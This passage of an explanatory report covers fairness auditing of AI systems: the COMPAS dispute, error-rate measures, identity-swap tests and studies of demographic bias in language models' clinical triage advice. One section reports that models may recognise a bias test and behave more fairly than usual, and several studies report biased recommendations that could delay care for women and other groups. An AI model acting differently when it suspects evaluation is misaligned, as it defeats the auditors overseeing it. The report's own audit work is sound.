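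Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They ask for calibration within groups, the same average score for truly positive people in each group, and the same average score for truly negative people. Call those two averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p. Rearranged, this is:

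(1 − p) × y = p × (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the equation can hold for two different base rates only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. This also applies to the tool that makes no wrong flags but misses some evidence, because its unflagged documents contain the evidence more often in the group with the higher base rate, so "unflagged" does not mean the same thing in both groups.

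Few offices need exact equality, and Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that this makes the conflict less serious in practice. They counted possible combinations of error rates and predictive values, and found many that kept every gap between groups within 5 percentage points when base rates differed by less than 20 points. They also searched real datasets for selections of people that roughly met all three requirements. They found many, but none for one Ukrainian school exam, where base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. The search used the true outcomes, so it does not show that a model could find fair selections before the outcomes are known.

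A tolerance of 5 points can also allow a large relative difference between groups. Suppose a better tool finds 80% of the evidence in both groups and has false positive rates of 8% in group A and 3% in group B. Its predictive value is 87% in both, and every gap is within 5 points. But it wrongly flags group A's documents at 2.7 times group B's rate, which would be hard to defend if a flag led to an investigation.

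Better prediction reduces the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They show that a weighted sum of the gaps in calibration and in average scores equals:

mean squared error × [P(G = A | Y = 1) − P(G = A | Y = 0)]

They call this the total unfairness budget. In the example, a flag counts as a score of 0.77 and no flag as 0.09, the shares of flagged and unflagged documents that contain the evidence across both groups. These scores give a mean squared error of 0.109. Group A supplies 67% of the documents with evidence and 43% of those without, a difference of 0.24, so the budget is 0.109 × 0.24, or about 0.026. Because the tool's error rates are the same for both groups, the whole budget comes from differences between the groups in how often flagged and unflagged documents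 contain the evidence. In tests on criminal risk scores, methods that reduced one gap tended to widen another, and they increased the budget when they made predictions less accurate. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small.

### The COMPAS dispute

Much of this theory grew out of an argument over COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The score is based partly on a questionnaire and does not use a language model. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts medium and high scores together as higher risk. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk.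 Among those who reoffended, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its higher-risk ratings were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own figures for predictive value were 63% and 59%, respectively. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the score by arguing that it was calibrated. ProPublica answered that the wrong predictions still fell unequally on the two groups.

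Chouldechova's identity shows how both sides could be right about the numbers. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates. With equal predictive values and true positive rates, this difference in base rates would make the Black false positive rate 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also identified a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova estimates that if the false positive rates had been made equal while predictive values stayed equal, the score would have missed about 70% of Black reoffenders, and suggests that letting predictive values differ may be preferable in some cases. One way to do this is to use a different cut-off for each group, which has legal difficulties.

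The recorded base rates may be biased because they are based on arrests, and police never identify the people responsible for many crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white people who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use. If police caught a smaller share of the white defendants who reoffended, the true base rates were closer together than 51% and 39%. Some white defendants counted as false positives would then have reoffended, and COMPAS's higher-risk ratings would have been more reliable for white defendants than they appeared. The near-equal reliability across the two groups that Northpointe relied on could therefore partly reflect unequal policing.

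ProPublica's dataset also had a processing error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the overall two-year reoffending rate should have been 36.2%, not 45.1%. Correcting the error changed the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Auditors should therefore check how an office recorded its base rates before they accept a difference in those rates between groups as the explanation for unequal errors.

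### Measures for four jobs

The choice of measure depends on how people will use the output. Neher and Wolfson (2026) make this point about clinical risk models in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. Whatever the main measure, publishing the counts of correct and wrong results for each group is sensible because it lets others calculate the other measures.

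For **clinical triage**, the main measure should usually be the true positive rate, measured at the number of alerts staff can handle. Roy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for sepsis alerts and for tools that predict which patients will return to hospital. A missed patient may go home without support or get antibiotics too late. In research they cite on septic shock, each hour of delay is associated with a fall in survival of about 7.6%. False alarms mostly take up staff time.

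False alarms also affect patients, which is a reason not to rely on this measure alone. If nurses find that a third of the alerts for one group are wrong, as in the running example, they may start to ignore the correct ones, so predictive value is worth monitoring too. Roy and colleagues also consider tools that predict death in hospital, where a false positive could lead doctors to discuss limiting treatment with a family too early. Calibration within groups probably matters more for these tools, because doctors read the scores directly. Whichever tool a hospital uses, a minimum true positive rate for every group is safer than strictly equal rates, because the hospital can't meet a minimum by missing more patients in the group it serves best.

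**Relevance and privilege review** happens in lawsuits, where each side must hand over relevant documents but may withhold privileged ones, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. The groups compared might be people with different first languages or dialects. For relevance, the true positive rate is again the natural choice. If a model misses messages in Spanish, workers who complained in Spanish may lose the evidence for their case. For privilege, both error rates matter, because missing a privileged document can expose confidential advice, and wrongly flagging a document as privileged can conceal evidence from the other side. Equal selection rates would make little sense here because executives write to lawyers far more often than warehouse staff do.

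Error rates have two drawbacks in legal document review. If relevant documents are rare, measuring the rates takes a very large sample. The rates also count every document equally, although one email can decide a case. An auditor could ask lawyers to mark the most important documents, then separately report how many of those the model missed in each group.

A tool that recommends criminal charges should be judged mainly by its false positive rate, because someone wrongly charged can lose their job or liberty. Chouldechova calculates the effect of a hypothetical rule that lengthens the sentence of everyone rated high-risk by the same amount. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra time were 12 months, the COMPAS rates would make the average sentence about 2.6 months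 longer for Black defendants than for white defendants.

It is hard to tell which recommendations are wrong, since an office's past charges may be biased. Experienced prosecutors could re-read a sample of files with names and race removed, but the police may still have described similar conduct differently for people of different races. Convictions are a poor guide to whether a charge was correct, because some people plead guilty to a weak charge to avoid the risk of a longer sentence. An auditor can compare selection rates between groups without knowing the correct charges, and so can use all cases with similar alleged conduct. A gap is a reason to investigate, but equal rates are weak reassurance, because a tool could recommend excessive charges for everyone. Counterfactual fairness requires that the recommendation would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. It also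 does not depend on knowing the correct charge, but it needs a different kind of test.

For **summaries of asylum interviews**, worst-group performance is the most useful starting point. An expert could list the facts in each interview that matter to the claim, and the auditor could then measure what share of them the summaries keep for each nationality and language. If a summary omits a threat or an arrest, an official may refuse asylum to someone who is in danger. A system could equalize the shares kept for each group without helping anyone, by dropping more facts from its best summaries, so equality alone is not enough. Equal grant rates would also be a poor target, because people from a country at war have valid claims more often than people from a peaceful one.

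The main argument against this measure is that, with dozens of small groups, the lowest score may belong to a group that was unlucky in the sample. The auditor should test the lowest-scoring groups again on new interviews before drawing conclusions. A minimum standard can also hide a persistent gap between groups that meet it, so the other groups' scores should be published too.

### Why free text does not fit these measures

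All of these formulas need a countable output, such as a flag or a score, and all except equal selection rates also need a reference answer to compare it with. Some legal models produce countable outputs. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tests a classifier that labels European Court of Human Rights cases with the articles allegedly violated. It compares 136 cases containing words for ethnic minorities, refugees or similar groups with 864 others. Across seven articles, selection rates differed by 12 percentage points on average, and the larger of the two error-rate gaps averaged 19 points. The gap in selection rates is hard to interpret because refugees may bring different kinds of complaints. The error-rate gap is uncertain because the groups of positive cases are small, and chance tends to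 enlarge a measure that always takes the bigger gap. The researchers left three other articles out of their main conclusions because too few cases involved them, with only five in the test set for one article.

Two summaries of the same interview can include different facts and both be good, so "true positive" has no meaning until someone decides what each summary must contain. Even then, counting retained facts gives an omitted date the same weight as an omitted threat. It also misses changes of tone, such as writing "claims" instead of "says", which can make an official doubt the applicant. This representational harm can differ between groups even when every rate in the table is equal.

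Free text has no cut-off for an auditor to adjust. A language model's token probabilities are not the probability that a whole summary is accurate, so calibration within groups does not apply to them directly. The model may also write a different summary each time it reads a file, so an auditor who runs it only once per document can mistake random variation for a difference between groups.

An auditor can ask yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether a summary mentions an injury, and apply the fairness measures to the answers. The result then depends on which questions the auditor asks. If none of them asks whether a summary casts doubt on the applicant, the audit will not find that summaries do so more often for some nationalities.

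## Changing only the identity in a document

An identity-swap test runs a model on two copies of a document that differ only in a person's stated or implied group, for instance "Black woman" in one and "White woman" in the other. If the outputs differ steadily in one direction, the model is responding to the group. The test needs no reference answers, so it suits jobs like recommending charges. Labour economists used the idea first. They sent employers otherwise identical résumés, and those with White-sounding names got more call-backs, as Young and Matthews (2026) recount in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

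### Running the test

The auditor starts with a random sample of the records that the model will read. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit by Young and Matthews, used a fixed template to turn real emergency records into 9,368 short cases. A template makes it easy to swap identities because the name and sex each have one slot. In an ordinary file, clues to the person's identity are scattered, such as "she" in a nurse's note, "her husband" in a letter, or a uterus in a scan report. The auditor has to change every clue or set the file aside.

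Next, the auditor removes documents where the attribute affects the right answer. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), clinicians wrote new cases and checked them against standard texts and guidelines, so that the first steps towards a diagnosis were the same for both sexes. With real records, experts can judge whether the attribute matters in each file before anyone sees the model's output. This step would remove most asylum files from a test that swaps nationality, because the danger an applicant faces depends on nationality.

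The matched versions can state the group or imply it through a name, a pronoun or a dialect. Young and Matthews wrote "a 38-year-old Black woman" in one version and gave only an age and a name, such as Lakisha Washington, in another. They used two names per group for six cases and ten names per group for 50 others. With a single name, an auditor can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of that particular name.

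Including a version of the document that states no group helps to show which groups' results change. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) starts with such a version and adds one phrase at a time about the patient's background. Because each added phrase also makes the document longer, the baseline should contain an irrelevant phrase of similar length. The baseline may still not be neutral, because a model may assume a group when none is stated. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models to guess the race of users who had given no sign of it, and two of the models answered "White" almost every time.

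Software can then compare the versions character by character to confirm that nothing else changed. The check must cover the instructions as well as the document. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a small pilot in *Instability Floors* in which a model changed its caution about controlled drugs in three of four cases for two of the groups they compared. They later noticed that only the reference version had reworded prescribing instructions, so they could not attribute the changes to the patient's identity.

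The auditor runs each version several times, because most language models choose their tokens partly at random. If the software supports it, the auditor can set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. Using the same seed for both versions removes some of the random variation. The auditor can also set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. This makes the comparison cleaner, but if the hospital runs its own system at a higher temperature, the audit has tested a different system. Bellibatlu and colleagues also advise running the versions in random order and recording the times, since a company can change a hosted model without notice.

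Finally, the auditor compares each pair of outputs, including any explanations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model may give the same final answer for both patients but add assumptions about one patient's lifestyle or willingness to take medicine.

### What a swap cannot change

The formal idea behind the test is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) writes the condition, that a person's output would be the same in another group, in roughly this form:

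P(Ŷ[S←s](U) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ[S←s′](U) = y | X = x, S = s)

S is the person's group, X is everything else the model knows about them, and U is the background that their group does not affect. Ŷ[S←s′](U) is the output in an imagined world where the same person, with the same U, belongs to group s′. Anything the group influences, including much of X, can also differ in that world.

If the hotel cleaner with the numb leg had been a man with the same damaged back, he might have held a different job and seen a different doctor, who might have written "leg numbness on walking" instead of "patient claims her leg goes numb". Dozens of pages could differ, but an identity swap only changes "she" to "he" and keeps the rest of her file, including the doctor's doubts. A model can therefore pass the test and still reproduce the disadvantages already in the record.

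A model can also fail the test for a defensible reason. Suppose that doctors under-record women's pain and a model corrects for this by giving more weight to women's own accounts. Changing the patient's sex then changes the model's output, yet the model may come closer to counterfactual fairness than one that ignores sex. Kusner and colleagues wanted algorithms to compensate for social biases in this way.

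Testing the full definition requires a causal model of how group membership shapes the record. A follow-up, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), presents this as an advantage because it forces people to state their assumptions. That is reasonable for a loan form with ten fields, but few offices could defend a causal model of 600 pages of clinic notes. The swap tests only whether the words that identify a group change the output, but an office can realistically run it.

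### A worked example

Suppose a hospital's model marks referral letters as urgent or routine. An auditor takes 500 letters and makes two copies of each, with a White patient in version A and a Black patient in version B.

| | B marked urgent | B marked routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marked urgent | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| A marked routine | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| Total | 82 | 418 | 500 |

The outputs differ in 42 pairs, a flip rate of 8.4%. The model marks 20% of the letters urgent in version A and 16.4% in version B, so the net gap is 3.6 percentage points.

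McNemar's test uses only the pairs that differ. If the patient's race had no effect, each of those 42 pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, and the auditor would expect about 21 of each. With b = 30 and c = 12, the statistic is:

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = 18² ÷ 42 ≈ 7.7

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.006). The 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 1 to 6 points, so the bias is probably real but could be small.

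This calculation treats the 500 letters as independent. Running ten letters 50 times each would also give 500 pairs but show little about other letters. Young and Matthews had this problem because they used only six cases. Even if all six differ in the same direction, the p-value cannot fall below 2 ÷ 2⁶, or about 0.03, which is not significant after correcting for the seven groups they compared with White men.

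Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their larger study, so they corrected for false alarms in two ways. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The result for the letters would count if it were the smallest of five p-values (0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01) but not of ten (0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005). The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported.

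### Separating bias from inconsistency

Some of the flips counted in the 8.4% rate would have happened without any change of race, so the rate is not the share of patients whom the model treats unfairly. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this variation by giving a model the same 16 cases ten times each. Its actions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs, from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature to zero removed the differences in three of the four models that the team ran on its own computer, but a hosted model's actions still differed in 2.3% of pairs.

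An auditor therefore needs to rerun identical text on the same model, with the same settings and for the same kind of output. If the model marks a letter urgent with probability p in version A and q in version B, the chance that one run of each will differ is:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The two terms in square brackets are the rates at which reruns of A disagree with each other and reruns of B disagree with each other. Bias adds only the square of the difference between p and q. If changing the patient's race lowered the chance of "urgent" by 3.6 points in every letter, it would add 0.036², or about 0.1 points, to the flip rate. The auditor might see 8.3% of pairs differ in reruns and 8.4% in swaps and wrongly conclude that the model is fair. The net gap reveals the bias because random flips tend to cancel out.

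The interpretation of the 42 flips also depends on the rerun rate. If reruns differ in about 8% of pairs, the model is inconsistent and leans modestly against Black patients. If reruns differ in only 1%, the edit caused most of the 42 flips, including many of the 12 that favoured Black patients. The net gap would then understate how much the edit affects the model's decisions, because effects in opposite directions partly cancel.

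Even then, the model may be reacting to changed wording in general. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed in 14.1%. They also repeated an earlier study of gender and writing style, comparing each edit with a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text. The edit had a larger effect than the paraphrase in only 5 of 120 tests, none of which involved gender. Comparing edits only with reruns would have been misleading. The edit's effect exceeded the random variation between reruns in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing.

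Comparing an identity swap with a paraphrase may be too strict a test, because the paraphrase may slightly change the medical meaning. A flip rate can also miss a consistent shift that seldom changes the final answer. When Yang and colleagues swapped gender in professional biographies, one model's answers flipped only 0.7 points more often than with a paraphrase, but its internal scores still moved reliably away from "professor" and towards "nurse" for women.

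If the auditor finds no gap, the report should give the smallest gap that the test could have detected. Young and Matthews found no difference that remained significant after correction in their smaller study, but they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations. An auditor can also plant a known bias in the results and check that the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this with triage rankings in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably tell a gap of 0.10 from zero.

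### Objections to the test

Many audits use vignettes, short cases that researchers invent or build from a template, which leave out much of what a reader would see in a real case. *EQUITRIAGE* lists what its own cases lack, including how the patient looks and breathes, whether they can walk, and what the ambulance crew reported. These omissions are a strong reason not to treat the results as estimates of harm in an emergency department. They matter less to the finding that a word can change the output at all, since a model whose output changes when "Black" is added to a ten-line case has a fault worth investigating. The effect may differ in size in real files. In a 600-page file, one name could matter less because there is so much other evidence, or more if the evidence conflicts. To find out, researchers need to swap identities in real files.

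Names signal class, age and sometimes religion as well as race, so a lower rating for Lakisha than for Emily could reflect what the model associates with poor families. Using many names reduces the effect of any one name's oddities, but it doesn't remove the class signal if most of the names chosen for one group suggest poverty. Where data allow, the auditor can choose names with similar class associations, and can compare the results with those from documents that state race directly. If a name swap changes nothing, the model may not have connected the name with a group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to infer race from names typical of Black Americans, two models answered "Black" between 5% and 36% of the time, depending on the model and the list of names, and the third almost never did.

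Some doctors will object that sex, age or ancestry can be medically relevant. Yang and colleagues accept this and say that their method measures sensitivity without judging whether it is appropriate. Removing the affected documents solves the problem for the rest, but the swap test then can't examine conditions that present differently in men and women, where a model could be badly biased. To check those conditions, the auditor has to use reference answers and compare error rates between groups.

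A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found that the measured gender bias changed when prompts looked more like a bias test. In *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), 14 models divided $10,000 among people asking for financial help. When the requests differed only in the names, the models mostly split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. When the requests also described different situations, which disguised the test, the gap was $121.

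Vohra and Ravikiran looked for a similar problem in hiring, lending and medical triage. When five models ranked identical files side by side, they later described the task, unprompted, as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They ranked all the files equal, as they also did when the files differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. A tie is a sensible answer for identical files, so it doesn't show that a model is hiding a preference. When the files varied in quality, the models described the task as a bias test only 2% of the time, and the researchers still found no racial difference that remained after correction. The models' ability to recognise a test is a good reason to avoid side-by-side copies, though the evidence that recognition conceals large biases is mixed. The safest design is to submit each copy separately, in the office's usual prompt, among ordinary files.

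Another reason to match an audit's format to the real job is that bias can differ between rating and ranking. Lukk found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking requests together. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in their three domains, but an office that ranks files still cannot safely rely on an audit that only rated them.

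### Stated and implied identity

A model that shows no bias when a record states a person's race may still show bias when the record only implies it. Developers train models to respond carefully to words like "Black", but may have done much less about surnames or ways of speaking. Researchers have directly compared the effects of stated and implied race, with mixed results.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models to complete sentences on sensitive topics. In some prompts the user stated an identity ("I'm Black Male"). In others the instruction was written in a dialect, such as African American English (AAE), a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. Stating "Black" instead of "White" raised one model's refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points, while using AAE instead of standard English raised it by only 0.6 points. The other model never refused. Almost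 all the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 2% were policy blocks. The researchers drafted the dialect instructions with a language model's help and checked them against linguistic guides, so native speakers might well find them unnatural.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had models rate 2,019 real tweets in African American English (AAE), and standard English versions of them, for traits such as intelligence and rudeness, with five runs per tweet. The models rated the AAE tweets worse even when nothing named the dialect. The gap grew when the two versions appeared side by side, and naming the dialect tended to widen it further. By contrast, some earlier research had found that models speak well of Black people when race is explicit and poorly when only dialect suggests it.

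Names can have much the same effect on a model's answers as nationality labels. In *Obscured but Not Erased*, Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) asked models questions whose correct answer was "unknown", such as which of two families had a home that was hard to sell because it smelled. Replacing "Indian" and "Iraqi" with typical first names reduced the errors, but GPT-4o's error rate was still 68% of its original level, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's was 76%. Deleting the nationality field from a file would therefore be a weak safeguard if the name stayed in.

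In the broadest comparison, Tonneau and colleagues sent three models 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least two signals led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race got the better result. About a third of the time, an auditor who used only one signal would have reached a different conclusion from the one most signals supported.

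This is partly because each signal brings other changes with it. Rewriting a request in AAE changes its grammar and reading level, and reading level predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations. One model never guessed that AAE users were Black, yet it showed the largest dialect gaps of the three. A person can be worse off because of how they write even if the model doesn't infer their race, and an audit should count that as a difference between groups if the task does not justify it.

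These studies mostly varied the identity of the user typing the request. In document review, the user is a clerk or a doctor and the identity belongs to someone in the file, so the size of the effects may differ. It probably still makes sense to test several identity signals and report each one separately, since an average could hide gaps in opposite directions. The auditor can learn which signals matter from the office's own records. A police file, for example, may contain a race box, a name and a quoted statement, and the auditor can change each alone and then all three together. Native speakers of the dialect should write the matched version of the quoted statement, and a standard English paraphrase with about as many changed words can serve as the control.

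## Testing recommendations made from patient records

A model that reads a patient's record can recommend how urgently to treat the patient, which tests to run and which drugs to give. Some of these recommendations change when researchers change only the patient's stated identity. Which group gets more care depends on the model, the illness and the question, so a published result is a poor guide to how a particular hospital's system will behave.

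### One emergency, 32 patients

In April 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a study in which Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half synthetic. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the researchers tested each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, kept the clinical details the same, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation.

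All nine models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients. These differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons. The income result is probably the hardest to defend, because a person's income doesn't change what a scan would show.

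The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as a baseline, but accounts of the study disagree about what the baseline was. *AI health literacy* gives it as the rate for other groups, while TechTarget, a technology news site, gives it as the rate that was clinically indicated. Suppose doctors would refer 5% of patients in these cases, and a model refers 30% of gay patients and 15% of everyone else. The model refers gay patients six times as often as doctors would, but only twice as often as it refers other patients. Part of the excess then comes from the model over-referring all patients, and only the rest is a difference between groups.

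A later study found almost the reverse. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 synthetic cases of dizziness and tested each with no label and with 33 sociodemographic labels. Twelve models answered five yes-or-no questions about every version ten times, producing 2.04 million responses. The models were 12.2 percentage points less likely to refer patients labelled as Black transgender women to mental health services than patients with no label, and 7.7 points less likely to refer those labelled as homeless. They were 4 points more likely to recommend brain imaging for patients labelled as low-income than for those with no label.

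The two studies used different models and cases, and the same recommendation can mean different things in each. For a dizzy patient, a mental health referral may mean that the model treats a psychological cause as likely. We therefore can't tell from the percentages alone whether a model that makes fewer referrals is giving more weight to the physical symptoms or failing to recommend help the patient needs.

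In the dizziness study, the gaps between patient identities were largest in ambiguous cases and shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. A plausible explanation is that a model gives more weight to the rest of the record, including the patient's identity, when the symptoms don't point to a clear answer. If so, patients whose records contain little diagnostic information are more exposed to this bias.

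Results on diagnosis and pain treatment are just as mixed. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, gave three Chinese models 19 published cases, each in 32 versions. Changing the patient's background significantly changed how highly the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases, but no group consistently did worse, although uninsured patients were at a disadvantage in two cases. The models recommended pain medication more often for men. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a test of ten models that recommended more or stronger opioids for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients while rating them more likely to become addicted. Young and Matthews's small study, by contrast, found no clear group difference in opioid recommendations.

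### Young women with a dangerous headache

The largest gap reported in the recent work is between male and female patients. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same patient message, describing two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Only the stated age and sex varied. Each model answered each version 30 times at a temperature of 0.3, choosing between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The table shows how often each model chose the emergency room.

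| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The gap at age 25 is statistically significant for all three models. But 30 answers to one message show only how the models respond to that message, and other symptoms could produce a smaller gap or none.

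Wong calls the proposed mechanism diagnostic substitution. The symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull, which can come from a tumour or from idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a rise in pressure with no visible cause. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. In Wong's account, when the patient is a woman of that age, the model makes IIH its leading diagnosis and recommends an ordinary appointment, because doctors usually manage IIH outside hospital. When the patient is a man, it gives more weight to a tumour and recommends the emergency room. The models rated the symptoms about equally severe for everyone, at 7 to 9 out of 10, so an audit of severity scores alone would have missed the problem.

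The gap disappears at age 65, when IIH is rare, which supports this explanation. Claude's answers about 25-year-olds also support it. Claude mentioned IIH for every patient, but in 97% of its answers about men it also listed a possible mass, and it referred the same share of men to the emergency room.

The named diagnosis can't be the whole explanation. Gemini mentioned a mass in 87% of its answers about the younger women but recommended the emergency room for none of them. Claude diagnosed 87% of the 38-year-old women with IIH and recommended the emergency room for all of them. A better-controlled experiment would state the diagnosis in the prompt and vary only the patient's sex, then fix the sex and vary the diagnosis.

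Across ordinary emergency complaints, the bias against women is much smaller, and some models don't show it. *EQUITRIAGE* compared 9,346 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's sex and first name. Five models assigned each case a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level triage scale on which 1 is the most urgent. The level changed in 9.9% of pairs for the most consistent model and 43.8% for the least consistent. When DeepSeek-V3.1's answers differed, it gave the woman the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. The ratio was 1.34 for Gemini-3-Flash and close to even for two other models, while Nemotron-3-Super showed a very slight bias against men.

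Young and Matthews then changed the patient's sex but kept the name. DeepSeek was still biased against women, but Gemini no longer was, so similar gaps can have different causes. DeepSeek also shows that fairness measures can conflict. Its triage levels were almost equally well calibrated to actual hospital admission for men and women, so an auditor who checked only calibration would have passed it.

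### When a base rate is sound medicine

Doctors rightly use base rates. Chest pain is more worrying at 70 than at 20, and IIH really is more common in young women. But urgency doesn't depend on which diagnosis is most likely. It depends on how much the patient would gain from immediate care, averaged over everything they might have:

expected gain = sum over conditions d of P(d | symptoms, sex) × gain(d)

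Suppose that each year, two in every 100,000 young men develop Wong's symptoms from a tumour and two from IIH, while two in every 100,000 young women develop them from a tumour and 14 from IIH. If there were no other causes, a man with these symptoms would have a 50% chance of having a tumour and a woman a 12.5% chance, so a model that treated the two chances as equal would be wrong.

Suppose emergency care is worth 10 points to someone with a tumour and 6 to someone with IIH, and that a doctor should recommend it whenever the expected gain exceeds 3. The man's expected gain is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, and the woman's is 0.125 × 10 + 0.875 × 6 = 6.5, so the doctor should recommend it to both. If emergency care were worth only 1 point to someone with IIH, the expected gains would be 5.5 for the man and 2.1 for the woman, and the doctor would be justified in recommending it only to the man.

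The dispute therefore depends on how much harm a delay does in IIH. Wong argues that IIH can cause permanent loss of vision, so the symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause. Another reason not to wait is that doctors can confirm IIH only after a scan has ruled out a tumour or a clot. However, no clinicians checked the models' answers, and the models used words like "urgent evaluation" for many of the appointments they recommended for women. An eye clinic the next morning might be nearly as good as the emergency room, while a routine appointment in three weeks would not be. On balance, the models' advice to the 25-year-old women looks like bias, mainly because they used a true fact about the likely diagnosis to lower the urgency without a good reason to think that waiting was safe.

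Recorded base rates can also be wrong, as with the arrest figures behind COMPAS. If doctors miss heart attacks in younger women, the records will understate how often that group has them.

Even a real average difference can mislead when doctors apply it to individuals. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes how a standard equation for kidney function multiplied the result for Black patients by 1.212, on the reasoning that Black people have more muscle. This made their kidneys look healthier and delayed referrals to specialists. Researchers refitted the equations without race in 2021. Muscle may well affect the test result, but race is a crude way to estimate a particular person's muscle mass.

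Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* that the Emergency Severity Index guidelines for emergency triage have no explicit rules based on demographics. They therefore count any change in a triage decision after swapping the patient's sex or race as bias, though they accept that sex could sometimes justify a different decision. In their tests, differences by sex were larger in some racial groups than in others, which supports testing intersectional groups.

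### Stereotyped patients

A base rate helps only if the model has it roughly right. In a 2024 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Zack and colleagues examined what GPT-4 associates with each disease by asking it to invent patients. When asked for a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, GPT-4 described a Black patient 97% of the time and a Black woman 81% of the time.

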